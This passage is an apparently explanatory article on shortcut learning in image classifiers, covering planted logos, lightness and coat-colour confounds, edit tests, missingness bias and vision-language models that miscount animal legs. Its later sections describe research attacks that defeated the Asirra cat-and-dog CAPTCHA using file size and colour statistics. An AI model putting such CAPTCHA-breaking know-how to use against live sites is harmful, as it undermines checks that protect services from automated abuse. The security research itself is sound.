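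The error comes from assuming that dogs will still carry the logo four times as often as cats. In the balanced test, dogs and cats carry it equally often, so the right constant is zero. A dog that would score 70% for "dog" on its appearance alone scores 37% when the logo is absent, and the network classifies it as a cat.

The calculation also suggests why the balanced test hurts performance more than the test without logos, though this explanation is an inference, not a finding of the study. If no picture has a logo, the network subtracts 1.386 from every score, which leaves their order and therefore the AUROC unchanged. In the balanced test, half of the scores go up and half go down. In a quarter of the cat-dog pairs, only the cat has a logo, which moves the two scores 2.77 closer together or past each other.

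A fixed cut-off does not give this protection. Without logos, an animal has to look 80% like a dog before the network's output reaches 50%, so the network would label many dogs as cats. An app that used such a network with the usual 50% cut-off could do worse on plain photographs than the AUROC of 86 suggests. Clark and colleagues do not report accuracies at a cut-off, so we don't know how much worse.

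A uniform shift should not change the order of the pictures, so it does not explain why, on photographs without logos, the confounded networks score 86.3 and the networks that never saw a logo score 89.8. The most likely explanation is that the confounded networks learned somewhat less about cats and dogs, because the logo already accounted for part of the labels and left less penalty to make the networks learn about ears and muzzles.

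### A cue with no exceptions

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used the lightness of the whole picture as the cue. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and adjusted each one to give its lightness values a set distribution. The average lightness was one half for normal pictures, one third for darkened ones and two thirds for lightened ones. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

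Networks trained on the confounded version scored 96.77 on new pictures of the same kind and 64.29 on the balanced ones. This drop of 32 points compares with 13 for the logo. On pictures of normal lightness, the same networks scored 87.02. Networks trained on the balanced version scored between 89 and 90 in every test.

The larger fall makes sense because no vehicle in the confounded set was dark, whereas only a fifth of the cats carried the logo. Bayes' rule therefore sets no limit on how strongly a dark picture should count as evidence of an animal. Suppose the networks ranked every darker picture as more animal-like than every lighter one, and used the contents only to rank pictures of equal lightness. In the confounded test, three quarters of the animal-vehicle pairs differ in lightness, and the animal is always darker. If the networks rank the remaining pairs correctly 87% of the time,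 the AUROC is 96.8. In the balanced test, 62.5% of the pairs differ in lightness and the animal is darker in half of those, so the same 87% on the remaining pairs gives 63.9. Both figures are very close to the measured ones. Lightness seems to have overridden the contents of the picture almost completely, even though the networks could tell animals from vehicles fairly well when lightness was no help.

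The two experiments also use different image collections, picture sizes and network designs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of exceptions. A series with the logo on 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the dogs would be more informative, but Clark and colleagues used only one confounded rate for each cue.

### Selecting photographs instead of altering them

A planted logo is artificial, and networks may rely on it because it is so much more uniform than anything in a real photograph. Choosing which photographs to train on can also create a spurious correlation, without altering the pictures. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gave the example of a training set of black dogs and white and brown cats. A model trained on it labelled a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

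In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this on a larger scale with the 25,000 labelled photographs from the Kaggle contest. They sorted the animals by hand into bright, dark and other. One training set had 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats. They left out the remaining third, which showed animals such as dalmatians and white cats with dark stripes.

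Judging by the unequal sizes, the Kaggle photographs appear to contain a weak correlation between coat colour and species that nobody planted. Among the pictures that Kim and colleagues could sort, the rule "bright means dog, dark means cat" is right 60% of the time, though the exact figure depends on how the researchers judged brightness by eye.

They trained networks on one set and tested them on the other, where the colours were reversed, and on Kaggle's 12,500 test photographs. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

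| Training method | Bright dogs and dark cats, tested on the reverse | The same, tested on Kaggle's test set | Dark dogs and bright cats, tested on the reverse | The same, tested on Kaggle's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| Pictures in shades of grey | 83.7 | 94.8 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| Training against the use of colour | 90.3 | 96.4 | 87.3 | 93.8 |

A network that relied only on colour would get every reversed picture wrong. The ordinary networks got two thirds to three quarters of them right, so they had learned a good deal about the animals even though colour alone would have been enough in training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the networks having already learned to recognise objects on ImageNet. Turning the pictures grey helped only partly, because a black cat is still dark in a grey picture.

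In the last row, a second network learns to recover the colours from the first network's internal measurements, while the first learns to prevent this. This raised accuracy on the reversed pictures by 15 and 21 points with the same training photographs. The first network could evidently have learned more from the animals' shape than it did under ordinary training.

The figures for Kaggle's test set are weaker evidence than those for the reversed pictures, which use the real labels. Kaggle withheld the labels for its test set, so Kim and colleagues trained another network on all 25,000 training photographs and used its predictions as labels. They describe the test set as free of colour bias, but if it has the same 60% tilt as the training photographs, it favours the networks trained on bright dogs and dark cats. Those networks also had more pictures to learn from.

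Later studies changed the split in ways that make their scores hard to compare. *Network Randomization* (2019) dropped ImageNet pretraining so that it would not influence the result. It also drew its validation pictures from the reversed set, so the researchers chose their training settings with some knowledge of the shift, which a developer normally lacks. *CosFairNet* (2024) describes a version in which 8,037 pictures follow the colour rule and either 80 or 452 break it. If the exceptions are spread evenly over cats and dogs, colour multiplies the odds by about 100 in the first case and 18 in the second, compared with four for the logo.

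Selecting photographs by fur colour keeps them real but gives less control than adding a logo. Black cats may differ from white cats in other ways, for example because cameras capture less detail in dark fur, and nobody can photograph the same cat in both colours. When Clark and colleagues add a logo, they know that nothing else in the picture has changed, so they can show that the cue itself causes the errors. The selected photographs support this finding by showing that a natural property of the animals can have a similar effect.

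With either method, a researcher who wants to measure whether a network uses the cue should compare dogs with the logo to dogs without it, and cats with it to cats without it. Comparing all the pictures with a logo to all those without would be misleading, because in the confounded collection even a network that recognised every animal perfectly and ignored the logo would answer "dog" for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, for linear models, that the best possible classifier on biased data gives answers that depend on the cue overall, but not among pictures with the same true label. Methods that force a network's answers to be unrelated to the cue across the whole collection therefore penalise correct answers as well.

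### Predictivity and availability

Bayes' rule determines how much weight a cue deserves if the network can read every cue equally well. In practice some cues are easier to extract from the pixels than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two influences. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that it points to the right label:

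ρ = P(y = sign(z))

where z is the value of the feature and y is the label, coded as +1 or −1. The logo has a predictivity of 0.8, since "logo means dog, no logo means cat" is right for 80% of the confounded pictures. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature and make use of it.

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data to vary predictivity and availability separately. They started with two hidden numbers, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut feature with a lower or equal one. They embedded both in lists of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for the best possible classifier and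 called the difference shortcut bias. It is zero for a network that weights the two features as that classifier does.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. They also relied more on the shortcut when it was less predictive, if it was available enough. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without a nonlinear step, such as the step in Clark and colleagues' network that sets negative values to zero.

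Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified network with a single hidden layer. Each feature has an amplification a and a strength μ, which increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a strength of 1.28, and 0.8 to 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than 1.52 times that of the other. This ratio can't be assumed to hold for photographs, because the derivation assumes a very wide network, tightly clustered data and an approximation to the nonlinear step. But the formula shows how a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a real disadvantage in predictivity.

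For pictures, they drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and varied the shapes' sizes. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape. When that shape's area gave it a fourfold advantage in availability, the network relied more on it even if it was the less predictive of the two. They found the same pattern in photographs of birds with land or water behind them. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than the best possible classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the effect.

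The logo ought to be an available feature because it is bright, has sharp edges, and is always the same shape. But there is no agreed way to measure availability in advance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers have no common definition of a "simple" feature. It describes one proposal, which is to check how easily a linear model can read the feature from the untrained network. The paper avoids the problem by using an artificial task, in which the answer depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and treating shorter strings as more available.

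A cue's availability is also hard to separate from its correlation with the label in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from the training process and found that the same shortcut scored as more available when its correlation with the label was stronger. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one. If the only evidence that a cue is available is that the network used it, availability cannot explain why the network used it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity in their artificial data by setting the availability themselves. For real photographs, they infer it from the network's excess reliance and test the inference by changing the background.

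Recent theory helps explain why an easy cue can also damage the learning of a harder one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, a frequent and strong spurious feature is learned faster than the core feature early in training, and that its influence persists. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers a task in which the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third input correlates directly with the label. The easy feature competes with the hard one and eventually suppresses it, and at the maximum possible correlation the easy feature always comes to dominate. These proofs concern small networks and artificial data, but they are consistent with the unexplained 3.5-point gap on cats and dogs without logos.

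A rough calculation shows how much of the damage in the logo experiment comes from each source. It assumes that cat scores and dog scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the network adds exactly the constant from Bayes' rule. Only the first row of the table contains measurements.

| | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, confounded training | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
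| Ideal use of the logo, with animals recognised as well as by networks that never saw it | 94.4 | 83.9 | 89.8 |
| Ideal use of the logo, with animals recognised as well as by the confounded networks | 92.8 | 78.7 | 86.3 |

The last row almost reproduces the measurements. The confounded networks seem to have given the logo about the right weight, given how well they recognised the animals. But they recognised the animals less well than they could have, which hurt their performance on all three tests. So the logo may have done harm by reducing what the networks learned about the animals, rather than by receiving too much weight. A direct test would be to freeze the networks' internal features and measure how much information about the animal they still contain.

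If the logo acts as a small but fair piece of evidence, better classifiers should suffer less from it. Under the same assumptions, a network with 99% accuracy on plain photographs would fall only from 99.4% to 98.4% when the logo became uninformative, because few animals would be unclear enough for the logo to decide. Clark and colleagues tested only one small network design, trained from random weights, so their 13-point drop should not be taken as typical of stronger networks. But the estimate for a stronger network holds only if it learns the animals equally well with the logo present. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a mathematical analysis of simpler models, shows that reliance on a spurious feature depends partly on regularisation, the setting that keeps a model's weights small, so the same photographs can produce different degrees of reliance under different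 training settings.

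## Editing test pictures to find out what a trained model uses

Planting a logo in the training pictures shows that a network can learn to use it. People who receive a finished classifier want to know whether that particular model uses logos, but they often cannot see its training pictures or retrain it. They can still run an edit test, which compares the model's answers to the same picture with and without one change. The model's weights stay fixed, so any difference between the answers comes from the edit.

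Clark and colleagues tested their networks on the same animals with and without logos, but the AUROC measures performance over a whole set of pictures. An edit test also shows which pictures the cue affects, because it measures the effect on each picture separately.

### The paired effect and the flip rate

The paired effect is the model's score for a picture with the cue minus its score for the same picture without it:

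effect(x) = s(x with the cue) − s(x without the cue)

Testers usually average it over many pictures. The flip rate is the share of pictures for which the model's final answer changes.

The table gives an invented example with five photographs. The suspect model learned from photographs in which the logo was four times as common in dog pictures as in cat pictures, and the control model learned from the same photographs without logos. The numbers are scores for "dog", and for both models a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "dog".

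| Picture | Suspect, no logo | Suspect, logo | Effect | Control, no logo | Control, logo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | +0.16 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Dog 2 | 0.37 | 0.90 | +0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Dog 3 | 0.27 | 0.86 | +0.59 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Cat 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | +0.53 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Cat 2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | +0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | +0.42 | | | −0.08 |

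The suspect model's average effect is 0.42, and three of its five answers (60%) flip. The model applies Bayes' rule to the logo: its presence multiplies the odds of "dog" by four and its absence divides them by four, so adding a logo multiplies the odds by 16 in every picture. The effect on the score varies from 0.16 to 0.59 because a score already near 1 can't rise much. The effect on the logarithm of the odds is 2.77 for all five pictures, so that scale is better for comparing different sets of pictures.

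The flip rate depends even more on the choice of pictures. In this example, a cat that scores below about 0.06 without the logo is still classified as a cat with it, and a dog that scores above 0.5 is still classified as a dog. A test set of only such pictures would have a flip rate of zero, even though the model uses the logo on every one. But many chatbots return only an answer, without a score, so testers can measure only the flip rate.

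The control model shows what the logo does to a network that cannot have learned anything about it. Here it lowers the dog score by 0.08 on average, perhaps because it hides some fur. Subtracting the control's effect from the suspect's gives

0.42 − (−0.08) = 0.50

If the control's score had risen by 0.30 instead, most of the suspect's effect would probably not have come from the logos in its training pictures.

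The subtraction assumes that the logo disturbs both models equally. The suspect model in the table was trained on pictures with logos, and covering the fur does not hurt its performance, so the correct figure is 0.42 rather than 0.50. Networks trained with the logo on half the pictures in each class, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, would be a fairer control.

Comparing flip rates requires tracking the direction of each flip. The suspect's rate of 60% is 40 points above the control's 20%, but the suspect's three flips went from "cat" to "dog" and the control's single flip went from "dog" to "cat". If flips towards "dog" count as positive and flips towards "cat" as negative, the difference is 80 points.

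Outsiders usually can't train a control model to compare with a commercial one, but they can use a control edit, such as adding an invented logo of the same size and brightness as the real one. If the real logo changes the model's answers and the invented one doesn't, covering the animal's fur doesn't explain the change.

### From a changed answer to a learned cue

A tester who concludes from such a result that a model uses logos on real photographs relies on four premises:

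1. The edit changes only the cue.
2. The edited picture is still a fair input, so the model's answer to it is a guide to its answers on ordinary pictures.
3. The answer changes because the model has learned a link between the cue and the class, and not because the picture is strange.
4. The cue that the tester added behaves like the one in real photographs.

Few edits change only the cue. An added logo covers part of the animal. An object pasted in from another photograph can have a sharp border, and convolutional filters respond to edges. If the tester removes a collar and uses a program to fill the hole, which is called inpainting, the filled area may contain something that is itself a clue to the label. Saving the result as a JPEG discards fine detail across the whole picture.

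The tester can address all of these by treating the unedited picture the same way. This can mean saving it again with the same settings, pasting in a patch of similar wall or fur, or inpainting an irrelevant region of the same size. A seam or loss of detail in both pictures can't easily explain why the model classifies them differently. The position should match too, because the comparison works less well when the disturbance falls on the animal in one picture and on the sofa in the other.

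### Blanked-out regions

The best evidence that an edit can mislead comes from tests that remove part of a picture. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a tester who removes a region has to fill it with something, often black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined how this affects classifiers trained on ImageNet. They divided 10,000 pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares.

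When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of a picture, the answers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture of a flatworm got a wrong label whichever squares they removed. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's new answers were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones. They call this missingness bias. It is hard to class as either a learned link or a reaction to an unfamiliar picture. ImageNet has a class for crossword puzzles, and a grid of black squares does look like one, so the network was probably applying something it had learned, but to the edit rather than the flatworm.

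A test that removes a logo by blacking it out could go wrong in the same way. Jain and colleagues found that the network's answers changed quickly even when they removed the least important squares first, although they judged importance from another kind of attribution map, whose reliability is disputed. They also tried LIME, which estimates how much each region of a picture matters by switching regions off many times. The regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 agreed across eight fill colours hardly better than random choices. Blacking out those regions changed the network's answers about as fast as blacking out random ones, so the test could not distinguish important regions from unimportant ones.

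Other fills helped little. Using the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the region reduced the bias but left some of the content in place. People could still roughly identify pictures that were blurred all over.

Jain and colleagues propose using vision transformers to avoid this problem. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, turns each into a list of numbers that includes its position, and then combines information across the lists. The later steps accept any number of lists, so the tester can delete some without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Even with blacked-out squares, the transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50. But deletion removes everything in a square, including any fur under a translucent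 logo, and a result for a transformer does not show what a convolutional network would have done.

The other solution is to train the network on pictures with half of the squares blacked out, so that black squares are no longer unusual inputs. This largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50. However, the retrained network is not the one under investigation, and may not use the same cues.

Missingness bias is also hard to distinguish from the reliance that an edit test is meant to find. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 everyday scenes and checked whether a model still listed the same remaining objects. ResNet-50's list changed more than the transformer's, which they attribute to the black patches where the people had been. But people often appear with certain objects, and a network that uses a person as evidence for a tennis racket should become less sure of the racket when the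 person is gone. Covering an equally large piece of background in the same scenes would help separate the two explanations.

### Edits that a program searches for

Testers sometimes let a program look for the edit. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a photograph x₀ and search for the picture x that makes the model most confident of a chosen class k, within a limit ε on the total change:

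maximise log p(k | x), subject to distance(x, x₀) ≤ ε

The search made an ordinary ResNet-50 highly confident in the new class without meaningfully changing the picture. Pictures edited this way are called adversarial examples. They show that a model's answer can change even when the edit adds no cue that a person could name.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on bird photographs with adversarial changes like these. They labelled each picture with the class the change was aimed at, which they chose at random so that the original content would not predict the label. The networks still classified about 86% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 88% after ordinary training, so the changes must have carried real information about the classes in a form that people don't recognise. A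 model's answer can therefore change because of a learned link without showing whether the model uses logos or collars, which is a good reason to choose the cue before the test.

Searches can still suggest cues to test. Boreiko and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial changes, and its edits did add visible features of the new class. The edits exposed a watermark as a spurious feature of ImageNet's Granny Smith class. However, the network classified only 57.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 18 machine-learning researchers judged just 38% of the edited pictures realistic. A watermark found this way is therefore only a possible cue until it is checked on the models people use. Boreiko and colleagues checked theirs on other ImageNet classifiers.

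### Adding, removing, swapping and generating

Adding a cue is the easiest edit to control, because it works on any photograph and leaves the other pixels unchanged. ImageNet-W, for example, is a copy of ImageNet's test pictures with a watermark added. But the added cue is an imitation. A real photographer's watermark may vary in size and brightness, and real grass reflects green light onto a dog's belly. If the model's output doesn't change, the imitation may have been too unlike the real cue.

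Removing a cue from photographs that contain it avoids the problem of a poor imitation, but the removed area has to be filled in. The two edits are more convincing together. If adding a logo to pictures without one raises the dog score about as much as removing real logos lowers it, the changes are unlikely to be due to a poor imitation or a poor fill.

Swapping replaces one version of a cue with another, such as a dog's collar with a cat's, or a lawn with a sofa. Both pictures can then have the same seams and the same covered area. But the result only compares the two versions. If a model treats both collars as equally strong evidence for "dog", swapping them will show no effect.

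None of these edits shows how much a cue matters in practice, because that also depends on how often the cue appears in real photographs. Suppose adding a logo flips 60% of answers, but only one real photograph in 100 has a logo. The logo's presence then decides about 0.6% of answers, if the real photographs with logos resemble the test pictures. A model like the suspect in the table also treats a missing logo as evidence for "cat", so the total effect could be larger.

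Image generators, which draw or redraw a picture from a written instruction, can now make edits that used to take a skilled artist, such as giving a dog a fifth leg. The edits leave no obvious seam, but the generator may redraw more than the tester asked for, and it can have learned the association being tested. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked a generator for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got the usual four. People therefore have to check the results, and they may miss small changes that a network picks up.

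### Animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues used such edits to test vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text and can answer questions about a photograph. An image generator drew common animals from the side and then added a leg to each. The researchers checked the pictures by hand and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had.

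On average, the models answered 2% of these questions correctly. In 94% of cases they gave the animal's usual number. On a smaller check set of unedited pictures, which also covered logos, flags and board games, they made no mistakes. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, got 5% and 3% of the edited animals right.

Adding a leg, unlike adding a logo, changes the right answer, so a low flip rate here is a sign of trouble. It shows that the leg had little influence on the model's answer, but not what the model used instead.

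The pictures were readable. People who saw them for two seconds gave the right number for 94% of the edited animals, and those who saw them for a fifth of a second did so for 50%. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects and count them, got 74% right. The failures were not limited to models from the same family as the generator. A Google generator produced the animals, and both Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number every time.

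Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder turns pixels into numbers for the language part of the model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, while the whole model performed at chance and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language part overrides it.

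That conclusion is plausible, but if only the five-legged animals went through the second round of generation, the simple classifier may have reached 95% by learning traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The whole model also scored only 66% on pictures of four or five plain rectangles, so poor counting probably contributed to its failure with animals.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) cover more subjects and newer models in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of generated pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, using multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning mostly switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. Sonnet 5 scored highest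 on the usual pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right.

The gap between 2% and 49.5% does not measure progress, because the two studies used different subjects, edits and forms of question. In the newer study, models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the generator had removed a part, but only 22% to 36% when it had added one. This may be partly because a missing leg could be hidden behind another, while an extra leg can't be explained that way. It can be only part of the reason, since the researchers checked that the edited region was fully visible. A test that used only additions would have made the models look better than they are.

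Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to find out what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points across all their tasks, but for the animals they cropped the picture to the legs, which also removed much of the animal. Both results suggest that recognising the subject encourages the usual answer, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

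### Whether "dogs have four legs" is a spurious correlation

Alzahrani and colleagues describe the expectations that vision-language models learn from text as spurious or stereotypical correlations. That label fits expectations about logos better than the expectation that dogs have four legs, which comes from biology and holds in almost any collection of photographs. A model that describes holiday pictures can rely on it. But the correlation is spurious for a vet's program that has to detect amputations, or one that checks generated pictures for mistakes, because it fails in exactly the cases those programs need to catch. In those uses, a model that answers from the correlation instead of from the picture is taking a shortcut.

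Bayes' rule can even justify the wrong answers up to a point. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's vision confuses four legs with five in one picture out of 20. When it registers five legs, the odds that there really are five are

(1/9,999) × (0.95/0.05) ≈ 0.0019

The model should then answer "four", and it will be right more than 99% of the time. If half of the test animals had five legs, the same observation would make five legs 95% likely. As with the logo, the model makes mistakes because the test pictures differ from its training pictures.

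Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw, but average accuracy rose just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning should have helped much more if the models failed only because they expected unusual pictures to be rare. Vo and colleagues went further, giving models labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 61%. The other model they tried, o4-mini, rose only from near zero to 8%, even though it now gave the usual number just 13% of the time. It had mostly stopped answering from prior knowledge but still could not count the legs.

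The o4-mini result weakens the common argument, made by Alzahrani and colleagues, that models with poor counting ability would spread their errors over many numbers, whereas 77% of the errors in their study were the usual number. A model that can't detect the legs clearly, and has no other evidence that the picture is unusual, would also do best to answer with the usual number. A high share of usual answers is therefore compatible both with poor vision and with failure to use visual information. Testing the same models on unfamiliar objects of similar size and shape, which have no usual number, would help to distinguish these explanations.

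## Traces of how pictures were taken and stored

An edit test can check only cues that somebody has thought of, and people looking through photographs mostly think of visible ones, such as collars and logos. Cameras and file formats also leave traces that nobody notices on a screen. By 2009, researchers had found one in the photographs from Asirra, the cat-and-dog puzzle for websites.

### File size as a clue to the animal

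Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez (2009), in *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs*, tried to break Asirra without analysing the pictures. They downloaded the labelled photographs that Asirra's developers had released for research, discarded two corrupt files and ran the other 24,998 through ENT, a program that checks how random a sequence of bytes looks. ENT measures the file's length, how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur, their average and a few similar properties, all without decoding the picture. They then used standard classification programs to try to predict the animal from these measurements.

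The simplest classifier in the study asks a single question. If the file is larger than 32,137 bytes, the answer is "dog", and otherwise it is "cat". This was right for 57.8% of files that had played no part in choosing the cut-off. The published error counts show how the files divide:

| File size | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,137 bytes | 8,985 | 7,013 |
| Larger | 3,514 | 5,486 |

An accuracy of 57.8% is low, but luck cannot explain it, because random guesses on this many files would rarely be more than 0.6 points from 50%. File size, which any computer shows in a folder listing, worked slightly better than a classifier Asirra's developers had built from the pixels, which used the amounts of different colours in each picture and reached 56.9%. If errors are independent, a classifier using file size would solve a twelve-picture puzzle about once in 720 attempts, compared with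 once in 4,096 for guessing.

File size is much weaker evidence about a single picture than the logo that Clark and colleagues planted. Large files are 1.56 times as common among dogs as among cats, whereas the logo was four times as common. By Bayes' rule, file size should change the answer only when the animal's appearance gives a probability of "dog" between 39% and 56%, compared with 20% to 80% for the logo. A network that recognises animals well would therefore gain little from file size. For example, the ResNet-18 in *learn export files by batchsize fastaiv2.ipynb*, a notebook that uses Kaggle's photographs, misclassified only 1.2% of the held-back pictures after one pass through the data.

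### Measurements that contain the file size

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also checked whether Asirra could fix the leak by making all files the same size. They removed file size from the measurements and trained again, then also removed the chi-square statistic, which measures how unevenly the byte values occur.

| Measurements left out | Type of classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many one-question rules combined | 58.0% |
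| None | Decision tree, which used only size | 57.8% |
| Size | Decision tree, using entropy, chi-square and average byte | 56.9% |
| Size and chi-square | Many one-question rules combined | 54.2% |

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues conclude that equal file sizes would not solve the problem. The third row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the chi-square statistic depends on the length of the file. If nᵢ is the number of times byte value i occurs and n is the length, then

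χ² = Σ (nᵢ − n/256)² / (n/256)

When a file doubles in length and the proportions of its bytes stay the same, χ² doubles too. The entropy H, the average information per byte, depends only on the proportions and is 8 bits when all values are equally common. For files close to that limit,

χ² ≈ 2 ln 2 × n × (8 − H)

A classifier that has χ² and H can therefore estimate n. For one of the study's own example files, a JPEG photograph of 4,914,423 bytes with an entropy of 7.91, the formula gives a χ² of about 613,000, and ENT measured 669,000. So the decision tree in the third row, which used both quantities, could have recovered much of the information the researchers meant to remove.

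The 54.2% in the last row is a better estimate of the accuracy that remains without file size. With 24,998 files, it is still far above chance. It may still partly reflect file size, though, because headers take up a larger share of a short file and so affect its entropy. The classifiers also differ from row to row, so the drops don't measure exactly how much each property contributes.

### Whether the leak is in Kaggle's files

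Kaggle's photographs come from Asirra, but the same photograph can exist as several files of different sizes. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues may have studied either of two collections of 25,000 files.

The archive on Microsoft's website closely resembles the 2009 corpus. *Dataset From Files*, a tutorial from the French engineering school ESIEE, found 25,000 pictures in the archive, in folders called "Cat" and "Dog", and three of the pictures failed a strict check. The 2009 corpus had the same two folders, equal numbers of cats and dogs, and two corrupt files. The tutorial's check also rejects pictures that open with a warning, which could explain the one-file difference.

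The picture files in Kaggle's own download are smaller on average than those in Microsoft's archive. The notebook's file listing gives 569,918,665 bytes for Kaggle's 25,000 training pictures, about 22,800 bytes each, and all of them opened. Microsoft's archive is 786.7 MB, or between 31,000 and 33,000 bytes per picture, depending on how Microsoft counts a megabyte. Both downloads are ZIP archives, which hardly shrink JPEG files, so someone probably resized or re-saved the pictures for one of the downloads.

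In the 2009 corpus, 36% of the files were larger than 32,137 bytes. That is easily consistent with Microsoft's average file size. To match Kaggle's average, the other 64% would have to average less than 17,600 bytes, even if every larger file were barely over the cut-off. This is possible but unlikely, so the published leak is probably in the files that Microsoft distributes. Kaggle's training files may well have a similar leak, since they show the same kind of photographs, but the 32,137-byte cut-off can't be applied to them, and anyone with the download could measure the right one in a few minutes.

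Kaggle's 12,500 test files average 22,758 bytes, within 0.2% of the training files, so any such leak probably extends to the test set.

### How file size can survive in the pixels

A neural network normally receives an image's pixels but not its file size. However, the properties that make a JPEG file large can remain visible after decoding.

A JPEG encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine patterns than for smooth ones. Weak detail rounds to zero and takes up almost no space, so a picture of a lawn needs many more bytes than one of a plain wall. The file also grows with the number of pixels and shrinks when the encoder rounds more coarsely.

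The Kaggle photographs vary in shape and size, according to Machine Learning Mastery. Most training programs resize them all to the same dimensions, such as 128 by 128 pixels. This can squeeze a wide photograph more than a square one, and a large original may look sharper after shrinking than a small one. Some fine detail from grass or fur survives, and coarse rounding in JPEG compression can leave faint edges between blocks. A network could learn to use any of these traces if they correlated with the label.

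The study doesn't explain why dog files are larger. Shelters may have photographed more dogs outdoors, against grass or gravel, and more cats on smooth blankets. Dogs may have rougher coats, or the people who photographed them may have used different cameras. All of this is conjecture, but the cause matters. A classifier can reasonably use coat texture because it is a property of the dog, while relying on differences between cameras would be a shortcut for almost any purpose.

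One could narrow down the cause by resizing every picture to the same dimensions, saving them all at the same quality and comparing the file sizes again. If the gap disappeared, dimensions or quality settings probably caused it. If it remained, dog pictures must contain more detail, and measuring the animals and their surroundings separately would show where.

### Colour, texture and edges

Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, showed how well simple pixel measurements can distinguish cats from dogs. He collected 13,000 pictures from the live Asirra service. According to Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, he divided each picture into a grid and recorded which colours occurred in each cell, regardless of how many pixels had them. This alone gave 77.1% accuracy, 20 points more than the developers' classifier had achieved with amounts of colour. Golle suggested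 that the presence of a colour depends less than its amount on how large the animal appears in the picture.

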